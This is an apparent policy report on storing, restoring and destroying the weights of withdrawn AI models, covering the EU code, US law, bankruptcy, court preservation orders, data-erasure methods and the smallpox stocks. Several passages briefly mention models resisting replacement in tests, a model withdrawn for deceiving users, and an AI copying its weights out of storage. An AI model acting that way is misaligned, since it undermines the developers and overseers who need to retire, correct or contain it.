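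A government can demand files and punish a company that hides copies, but it may struggle to hire people who understand the files. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Union's AI code of practice raised this problem about the EU's regulator, the AI Office, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. But guarding old files is duller than testing new models and may not attract the same people.

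Government policy can also change quickly. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind an export rule on AI because it "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security noted that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Whether or not they were right, a company in that position would be unlikely to want the same government to store its best models.

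### When the custodian wants to use the models

Both intelligence agencies and thieves could use a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Two cases from the UN camps serve as warnings. South Sudan's government chose sites it wanted for its army, and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the transit centers were so close to army camps that some residents were vulnerable to army recruitment.

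A written promise not to run the models would be weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's downloadable models for military purposes even though the license explicitly banned this, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. A custodian that had signed an agreement and accepted inspections would be easier to hold to its word than an anonymous downloader. But a state could cite national security and refuse to answer questions.

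*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a Chinese system in which the state would hold the identities of the people behind AI agents. It advises against state escrow unless courts can be shown to constrain the authority in charge. The same test is sensible for model weights. A government should hold a readable copy, or enough key shares to make one, only if a court can find out what the government is doing and order it to stop. Dividing the key among several agencies would not be enough, because the same government appoints them all.

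### Independent and international custodians

The main attraction of an independent trust is that it has no use for the models. It can refuse to release its share of a key, but it can't search a developer's premises without permission, so it would need a law giving it a right of entry. It would also need an income that doesn't depend on the developer's approval each year, or it might hesitate to report a failed inspection.

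*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme it calls model locking, which could give an outside body control from the start. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorized chips could run the finished model. The developer could train and test the model but would need the outside body's approval to deploy or transfer it. If this worked, inspectors would have far fewer readable copies to look for. But the outside body would also have power over every release, a much larger role than guarding withdrawn models. Model locking also wouldn't help with models that already exist.

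Holding the weights would be hardest for an international body. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could reassure other countries by placing money, assets or perhaps computing resources in escrow, to be returned only if it kept its commitments. One difficulty is that a country with powerful AI might steal the deposit back. The escrow holder might be able to destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed the attempt, but weights make poor collateral because this threat means little if the depositor has kept a copy.

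An independent trust with legal powers of inspection is probably the best choice to hold the few models that need special custody. A government would have to create those powers, but it wouldn't need to hold the models. An international body could keep a copy of the register or one key share without taking charge of the files.

### Would a visible vault reassure the public?

The United Nations suspected that the main appeal of cantonment may be political. A camp gives the press pictures of armed groups under control, which can increase confidence in the peace process. It also boosts the government and lets the armed groups show their commitment.

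A minister could also show the public pictures of a guarded building during a recall, but these would not show whether copies existed elsewhere. If a copy turned up, the public might lose confidence in the whole arrangement, including the parts that worked.

Demobilization camps frightened the people who lived near them, and the United Nations warned that rumors about the people inside could lead to riots. It recommended steady communication and committees that included local people. People living near a vault of withdrawn weights might reasonably worry about a building that foreign states want to steal from. A custodian could get most of the political benefit of openness by publishing its audit results and the names of the people in charge, while keeping the address private.

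### How long the duty to guard lasts

The clearest existing rule is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that although the Code is voluntary, the Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that its most advanced models are secure.

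Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect such a model and the physical infrastructure around it against theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Retiring a model therefore doesn't end the duty. A summary by the Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), replaces "securely deleted" with "decommissioned", which could mislead a company into relaxing its security once it stops offering a model.

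The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The rules apply to companies with models on the EU market. It is less clear how far they cover models that developers never sell there, which may include some of the most dangerous.

Commitment 6 also exempts a company from protecting a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anybody can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already available for free.

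As downloadable models improve, more withdrawn models qualify. Suppose that the best downloadable model always trails the best closed one by a fixed number of months, and that a company's model was the best available when it came out. The time it still needs protection after retirement is then

lag − age at retirement

or nothing, if the result is negative. Ku and Siddiqui examined 22 model retirements at three companies and found a median age of 16.45 months, with a range from 3.9 to 40.3 months.

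| Lag of downloadable models | Model retired at 3.9 months | Model retired at 16.45 months | Model retired at 40.3 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 8.1 more months | None | None |
| 24 months | 20.1 more months | 7.6 more months | None |

With a lag of 24 months, 17 of the 22 models would still have needed protection when they retired. Models that were never the best available would qualify sooner. A model its developer withheld would take longer if it was ahead of everything on the market, and a one-year lead would add a year.

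*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can revoke the release of downloadable weights, so a model that qualifies is unlikely to lose that status. But a host could take down the official download, and the Code leaves open whether a company would then have to start protecting its old model again.

### Where capability is a poor measure of danger

The exemption depends on capabilities in general, and the Code gives no method for comparing them. A withdrawn model could be worse than a free one at writing, mathematics and most other things but better at designing a cyberattack. Elsewhere in the same chapter, a company that wants lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model may have to show that the model meets that standard for each major risk separately. The exemption would be safer if it also required a separate comparison for each major risk.

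How dangerous a model is also depends on how it tends to behave and what people connect it to. Under the Code's other rules, companies may consider a model's tendencies when they define levels of risk, and they must update their risk report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do. A thief could make all those changes to a stolen model, but other people could make them to the free model too, so the theft matters only if the stolen model gains more from them.

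Some models are dangerous for reasons that a capability test would miss. A model withdrawn because it deceived its users could harm whoever runs it next, even if a stronger and more honest model is freely available. A developer's internal version without safety training may be more useful to a criminal than a slightly stronger public model that refuses harmful requests, at least until someone removes the public model's safeguards.

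A custodian should therefore treat the exemption as a reason to review a withdrawn model. It should end special custody only if a downloadable model matches the withdrawn one in every dangerous ability that matters and any other reasons for the withdrawal no longer apply.

### What American rules cover

No US federal rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify who must store a withdrawn model, or for how long. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, covers the security of government systems, a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and voluntary reviews of models before release. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

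Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two models anyway. According to Just Security, it most likely did so under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls can stop a company from transferring a model to a foreigner, but they are not designed to make the company store it safely at home.

California comes closer to a rule on custody. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer. That would cover a model the developer withheld, but apparently not one it sold and then retired.

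### Paying in advance for a fixed term

UN planners must make sure they have resources for a whole demobilization program before they start. In countries with a peacekeeping mission, compulsory contributions from UN members can help fund disarmament and demobilization. Elsewhere, the United Nations relies on national budgets and voluntary donations, which are easier to cut. It also wants the parties to agree on the number of fighters at the start, because vague criteria can bring in more people than the program can afford.

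A custodian can avoid the last problem by collecting a fee for each model when it arrives. The fee depends heavily on how long the holding will last. Suppose, for illustration, that guarding and inspecting a small collection costs $2 million a year and that the custodian can invest the money at 3 percent above inflation.

| Length of holding | Money needed at the start |
|---|---:|
| 5 years | $9.2 million |
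| 10 years | $17.1 million |
| No end date | $66.7 million |

The developer should normally pay, since it chose to build the model and may want it back. If a government orders the withdrawal over the developer's objections, there is a fair case for sharing the cost. Yearly installments would be easier on the developer's budget, but they could stop just when the custodian most needed them.

The United Nations also recommends fixing the length of a stay in advance, making it no longer than necessary and enforcing the limit strictly. The UN's one-month maximum doesn't suit files, but a custodian could still set a fixed term, such as three years, and review every six months whether downloadable models have caught up. Extending the term should require a new decision and a new payment. Otherwise people will put off deciding what to do with the file, because leaving it in a safe is easy.

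A fixed term and money set aside in advance also protect the arrangement if the parties lose interest. The United Nations warned that the commitment of governments and armed groups "can waver or disappear", while whoever runs a camp remains responsible for the people in it. A company may sign a custody agreement during a public scare and regret it two years later under a new chief executive. The agreement should therefore be hard to cancel and should remain in force if the company closes.

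### If the developer goes bankrupt or is sold

When an American company goes bankrupt, almost everything it owns becomes part of an "estate" used to pay its debts. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that the company can reject burdensome contracts that are still running and, under certain conditions, sell assets free of earlier claims. A bankrupt developer might therefore try to reject its custody agreement and auction the withdrawn weights. Nobody knows how a court would respond, because there have been virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets. The 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai offers little guidance because it mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's technology.

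A custodian may be safer with a license than with a simple storage contract. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licensee of weights protected as trade secrets could probably keep its rights after a bankrupt developer rejected the agreement, as long as it kept paying royalties. A trust could therefore take a license to store and test the model for a token fee. This would protect the trust's own access but wouldn't necessarily prevent a sale of the developer's copy. If that copy were encrypted and the trust held an essential share of the key, a buyer couldn't use it unless a court ordered the trust to cooperate.

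Wu (2026), in *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, describes a similar weakness among US defense contractors. Private equity firms bought more than 1,500 of them between 2000 and 2022, typically with borrowed money. Congress wrote bankruptcy law to get the most value out of a failing company and national security law to restrict who can hold sensitive contracts. These aims conflict, and Wu warns that assets critical to defense can fall into unsafe hands.

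Wu also explains that a bankruptcy trustee can reclaim some payments made to creditors in the ninety days before a filing. A custodian should therefore collect its money before the developer shows signs of financial trouble.

Bankruptcy law offers a limited example of outside scrutiny of a sale. When a bankrupt company wants to sell consumers' personal data, the court must consider a report by a privacy ombudsman, but Spencer Fane notes that the ombudsman can't veto the sale. An expert on model security could review sales of model weights in the same way, but would need at least the power to delay a transfer, because a court that cancels a sale afterwards can't be sure that the buyer has deleted every copy.

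Mergers create a simpler problem. Wu points out that the laws restricting the transfer of US defense contracts don't stop someone from buying the whole company that holds them. A custody agreement that only prohibits a developer from transferring weights would leave the same gap. The agreement should also cover changes of ownership, and let the custodian collect the files or the developer's key share before the new owner takes control.

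### When a court orders that data be kept

A lawsuit can prolong a holding. In May 2025, during a copyright case over AI training, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT answers it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that, with 300 million weekly users, complying would take "months of engineering time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*. A second judge upheld the order on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

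Wang ended the general duty on October 9, about five months after imposing it. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from certain flagged accounts, as Willison noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025).

The order concerned records of conversations, not weights. But if a case depended on how a withdrawn model behaved, a court could well order its owner to keep the model too. Such an order could conflict with a promise to destroy the weights by a certain date.

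Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion for part of their data, and to record costs and privacy burdens so that they can later ask a court to narrow or end the duty to preserve data. A custodian of model weights can easily keep one model while deleting others. The risk of theft would be a better argument for relief than cost, since a few terabytes are cheap to store.

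Before anyone erases a file or destroys a key share, the custodian should ask its own lawyers and the developer's whether any order requires preserving the model. Each key holder also needs to know about such an order, because if opening the file takes two of three shares, two holders who destroy theirs on schedule make the evidence impossible to open.

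## Restoring, keeping or destroying the weights

When a holding's term ends, the custodian can return the model to use, keep it for another term or destroy it. A custodian who keeps the model can still restore or destroy it later, but destroying the last copy is permanent.

### Why keep an old model?

In its 2025 commitments, Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about what happens to retired models. Researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. Some users find a particular model especially useful or compelling. Some models have resisted replacement in tests, and the company hopes that less alarming retirements will make this rarer. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

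The research argument is hard to dispute, since records can't show how a model would answer a new question. Anthropic also stores a report with each model's weights, containing the interview transcripts and its analysis of how people used the model. The argument about resistance to replacement has weaker support. The tests show that some models resist, but Anthropic cited none showing that a promise to keep the weights makes them resist less. The promise may still be worth making because it costs little to keep.

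Users can feel strongly about losing a model, as GPT-4o shows. OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model once because some subscribers wanted more time to switch and preferred its warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users, or 100,000 people for every 100 million, still chose it on a given day. Business customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

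OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the weights. In *Deprecations*, its schedule for developers, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. It defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard programming interface. A company could shut down a model in this sense and store the weights, keep using them internally or delete them. In a forum post titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, one developer asked OpenAI which it would do with GPT-4o's weights.

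Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3's weights and left the model available to paying users. It also lets programmers apply for access and says it intends to approve requests liberally. It has not promised the same for later models. Claude Opus 3 can't be sealed while people still have access to it.

### What the critics say

The programmer Simon Willison dismissed the idea that Claude Opus 3 has morally relevant preferences about its retirement. He called current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Willison still fully supported archiving the weights, so the policy doesn't depend on the welfare argument.

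Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments and said they went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He thought much more remained to be done, especially in finding practical ways to keep old models accessible in some form. Because the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, he suggested that the company arrange for somebody else to take over if it fails while the weights are still unsafe to publish. Other commentators told Anthropic to publish its retired models, which Mowshowitz thought unreasonable because it would give away trade secrets. A commentator known as Janus doubted that publication would be good for the models and asked whether people would want their own brains open-sourced.

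Several people also distrusted the retirement interviews, because they found recent Claude models more guarded with Anthropic's staff than with outsiders, and suggested using outside interviewers. Mowshowitz agreed that more varied interviews would help, but he doubted that the models are any more "real" with outsiders than with Anthropic, since both settings influence the answers.

Even if a model has interests, storing its weights doesn't obviously serve them, because a stored file performs no computation and presumably experiences nothing. If never running again harms a model, the harm begins when its developer switches it off, and keeping the file only preserves a chance to undo it. Theft might be worse for the model than deletion, since a thief could run it however they liked. Concern for a model's welfare is therefore a reason to store its weights securely, but a poor reason to keep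 them no matter how high the risk of theft.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks the welfare argument deserves some precaution, but he objects to an unconditional promise. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines a company discovering after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI model might copy them out. Anthropic would have to break its promise, and he thinks the scenario is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have made one.

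He also rejects keeping weights to placate a model. He argues that if people have to choose their policies to avoid provoking an AI system, its developer should never have deployed it. This is good advice about what to build, but it doesn't help a company that has already built such a model. His objection to the unconditional promise is stronger, because Anthropic's commitment covers every publicly released model, with no exception for dangerous ones. The recall of June 2026 might have forced a decision about such an exception, but the government allowed the models back within three weeks.

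A better promise would be to keep every model unless an independent body finds it too dangerous to store. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested something similar for dangerous models, with researchers studying them in an offline, high-security facility before the custodian permanently deletes them on a date set in advance.

### When destruction is the better choice

Theft is as irreversible as deletion, and the risk of it accumulates for as long as a model is in storage. If a vault has a 0.2 percent chance of losing a model each year, the chance over ten years is about 2 percent. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that somebody will need the model during that time. Leaving aside the cost of guarding it, keeping the model is worthwhile only if

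harm from theft < (0.10 ÷ 0.02) × benefit of having the model when needed

or about five times the benefit. An ordinary retired model passes easily, because a thief could download something similar for free. A model that would substantially help somebody build a biological weapon fails, since the harm could be thousands of times greater than the loss to research.

The calculation assumes that destroying the custodian's copy ends the risk. If another copy survives, the custodian gives up the model's benefits and removes only part of the danger. Destruction is therefore most useful for a model that its developer never released, because few copies ever existed. It is less useful for one that ran for a year in several companies' data centers.

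Waiting is sometimes a good alternative. If freely available models will probably match a dangerous model within two years, the dangerous model can stay in the vault until then, with a 0.4 percent risk of theft, and researchers can have it afterwards.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies delete models because of how they obtained their data, rather than because of what the models could do. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC began with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of deceiving customers about facial recognition. The company had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and, as the World Privacy Forum explained, the models it had built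 from photos used without consent. The FTC reasoned that a company that kept the model would still benefit from the data.

By January 2024, an FTC official was calling orders to delete data and algorithms a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The agency has since become more cautious. In spring 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", though Law360 reported that he didn't rule it out.

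He was speaking on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. In 2014, OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. On April 7, 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

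A company's statement that it has deleted a model is much weaker evidence than a search followed by witnessed destruction. Clarifai may well have deleted everything, but it had held the photos for twelve years.

If the objection is to particular training data, a developer could in principle replace the model with one trained without that data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this by rerunning part of a model's training without selected examples. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched that of a separately run reference. The method works only if the developer recorded the original run in detail and kept a checkpoint from before the first unwanted example.

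Repeating the training from the first unwanted example onward can also be expensive. If 99 such examples are scattered at random through the run, the first comes on average 1 percent of the way through, so the developer has to repeat the other 99 percent. Few of today's withdrawn models are likely to have the necessary records, and somebody would still have to destroy the original weights.

### How to destroy a stored model

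NIST, the US standards agency, replaced its guidelines for erasing storage in September 2025. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, described three methods:

- Clearing usually means overwriting the data with ordinary write commands. It stops simple attempts at recovery.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the drive usable.
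- Destroying gives the same protection and leaves the drive unusable.

Weights in special custody need purging or destruction. Clearing is unreliable on flash drives, which have spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a user can see only 900 of a drive's 1,024 gigabytes. The other 124 gigabytes could hold 8 percent of Kimi K3's weights. Overwriting a drive many times, once a common practice, adds very little protection.

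Physical methods can fail too. A powerful magnet doesn't erase flash memory and may be too weak for newer hard drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely. A 20-terabyte hard drive with ten platters holds roughly 150 megabytes per square millimeter of recording surface, so a fragment two millimeters across could hold more than a gigabyte. Melting or burning the drive is safer.

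For a model that the custodian has encrypted, with the key divided among several holders, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. The custodian confirms in writing who has authority to order the destruction, and that no court order or records law requires anyone to keep the model.
2. It announces the date and gives the developer and researchers 60 days to object.
3. Inspectors search again for other copies, including backups, training checkpoints and copies at cloud companies.
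4. Staff save the model's hashes, its fingerprint and the reports on its behavior.
5. Inspectors check that the encrypted file's hash matches the one recorded at the sealing, which shows that they are destroying the right file.
6. The key holders destroy their shares in front of witnesses.
7. Staff purge or destroy the drives and check that each operation finished without errors.
8. The witnesses sign a certificate for each drive.

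The draft lists what a certificate should contain, including the drive's maker and serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result, when and where. Recording any backups is optional, but it should be compulsory for model weights, because they could be restored from a backup. A complete set of certificates would help a company show that its duty under the EU's code to guard the model has ended.

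### Destroying the key instead of the file

Overwriting a 20-terabyte hard drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key and leaves the encrypted file in place, typically takes a fraction of a second.

Erasing a model by destroying its encryption key works only if the cipher is strong, the custodian knows where every copy of the key is, and somebody destroys them all. Chandramouli and Hibbard also rule out the method for any drive that held the data before encryption was turned on, because readable remnants may survive. A custodian should therefore write the encrypted model to a new drive at the sealing. The developer's original drives held the model unencrypted, so somebody has to purge or destroy them.

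The draft cautions about keys that have been backed up or placed with a third party. According to NIST's notice of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the published version clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable. This matters because a sealed model depends on outside key holders.

Dividing the key makes it harder to save a model secretly. If opening the file takes two of three shares, one holder who secretly keeps a copy can't save the model once the other two shares are gone, but two dishonest holders could. The threshold also determines who can destroy a model without permission. Any two holders can do so under this scheme, and any one could if opening the file took all three shares.

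Destroying the key still leaves an encrypted file that somebody could steal and keep until the cipher can be broken. Where it can, a custodian should therefore destroy the key first, because that is quicker, and then destroy the drives.

### What witnesses can confirm

Witnesses can confirm that a particular drive went into a furnace. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that unless an organization has tracked its drives since acquiring them, its certificates show that it erased certain drives, but not that it erased all the drives it should have.

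Searching can reduce the doubt. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden copy exists, and that a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) ≈ 11 percent

A second independent search that finds nothing lowers the chance that another copy exists to about 6 percent. But if half of the original 20 percent represents copies no search can reach, such as a drive in an employee's attic, the chance never falls below 11 percent, however often the inspectors look. Witnessing the destruction of the known copy doesn't change any of these figures.

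An honest certificate would therefore state that the witnesses saw the listed copies destroyed and describe the searches, without claiming that the model no longer exists. The custodian should also keep the fingerprint indefinitely. Inspectors could use it to recognize a copy that turned up years later, and nobody can run a model from a fingerprint.

### Erasure at a vault or by a visiting team

Weights are easier to destroy at a vault. The drives there hold only withdrawn models, so nobody has to save other data first. The custodian can install a suitable furnace, and the same witnesses can watch twenty models being destroyed in one visit.

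A visiting team may find a model on drives that also hold the developer's current work. The draft guidelines prefer erasing the whole drive, because pieces of a file can end up in areas that are hard to erase separately, but the developer will want to keep its current work. In rented cloud storage, the team may be unable to reach the physical drives. Destroying the encryption key may then be the only practical method, and it is reliable only if the model was encrypted before it was stored there.

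These difficulties mostly disappear if the team has already sealed the model on its own drive in a safe. The key holders can first destroy their shares of the key, which leaves only unreadable data on the drive. A courier can then take the drive to a furnace with little risk, provided somebody records each change of hands, as RAND recommends for retired hardware.

Under either design, inspectors return to the developer and its cloud partners for the final search for other copies, and they may have to erase any they find there.

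### The smallpox virus that nobody destroyed

Two laboratories officially hold the smallpox virus, although the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other is near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*.

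Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts that in 1996 WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, set another date for destroying the smallpox virus, then postponed it repeatedly. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized "further, temporary, retention". KFF reported that in 2011 the Assembly rejected an American plan for a five-year delay and put off the matter for three more years. In spring 2026, 33 years after the original date, WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta stock again.

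Supporters of each delay could cite unfinished research, some of which succeeded. The United States approved the first smallpox drug in July 2018. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that a majority of its expert committee still wanted live virus to develop further drugs, though most members saw no need for it to develop new vaccines. According to Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026), a review commissioned by WHO had concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

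The United States and Russia, which hold the smallpox virus, led the campaign to keep it. The World Health Assembly also sought consensus on a date for destroying it, so disagreement meant the virus was kept. A custody agreement for model weights should therefore specify what happens if the parties can't agree. For a model withheld as unsafe, the custodian could destroy the weights at the end of the term unless an independent body voted to extend it. For an ordinary retired model, the default should be to keep the weights.

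The virus has been in storage for a long time, but WHO still sends inspectors to both laboratories every two years, and researchers need its permission to work with live virus. In 2026, the inspectors found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. This combination of central storage and visiting inspectors has worked well for the stocks that WHO knows about.

In June 2014, however, 16 forgotten vials from the 1950s turned up in another American laboratory, and six of them contained live smallpox virus. Scientists sequenced the full genome of each of the six, and WHO staff and other witnesses then watched the specimens being destroyed. Those vials would still have been in the laboratory even if both official stocks had been destroyed in 1993.

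Some people argue for keeping the official smallpox samples because others may be hidden elsewhere. This argument is weaker for models, because a custodian can keep a fingerprint to identify copies without keeping the model itself. In both cases, destruction doesn't prevent re-creation. WHO acknowledged that scientists can now make the virus from public information and ordinary laboratory procedures, and a developer could train a similar model again after destroying the weights.

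### Returning a model to use

Who should approve a model's return depends on why it left service.

| Reason for withdrawal | Who should approve the return | Main thing to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Routine retirement | The developer | Whether old safeguards withstand new attacks |
| Government recall | The developer and the agency that ordered the recall | The fault that led to the recall |
| Withheld as unsafe | The developer, the government and an independent custodian | Every serious danger, starting from scratch |

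Releasing a model withheld as unsafe needs stricter approval than opening its file, which takes two of the three key holders. Two holders may reasonably open a model for a test, but they shouldn't be able to release it to the public over the third's objections.

Engineers should first decrypt the weights file on an offline machine and check its hash. Next they can rerun a few hundred prompts from before the withdrawal, using the same software and settings, and compare the new answers with the saved ones. A large difference would suggest a missing component, such as a classifier that used to screen requests.

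A withdrawn model needs new safety tests before it is restored. Since its withdrawal, people may have found better ways around its safeguards, and newer software may let it work for longer or use more tools. The restored model can therefore be more capable than it was before, even though its weights haven't changed.

Testers need many attempts to detect rare failures. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it:

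1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If none of the 3,000 attempts gets through, the testers can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of attacks of the same kind would succeed, but they learn little about attacks they haven't thought of. Access should therefore return in stages, starting with a small group of known users, and the custodian should keep the sealed copy until the wider release has gone well.

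Every server and cloud company that runs the restored model gets a new copy. If the developer withdraws the model a second time, the old register will be out of date and the inspectors will have to search again.
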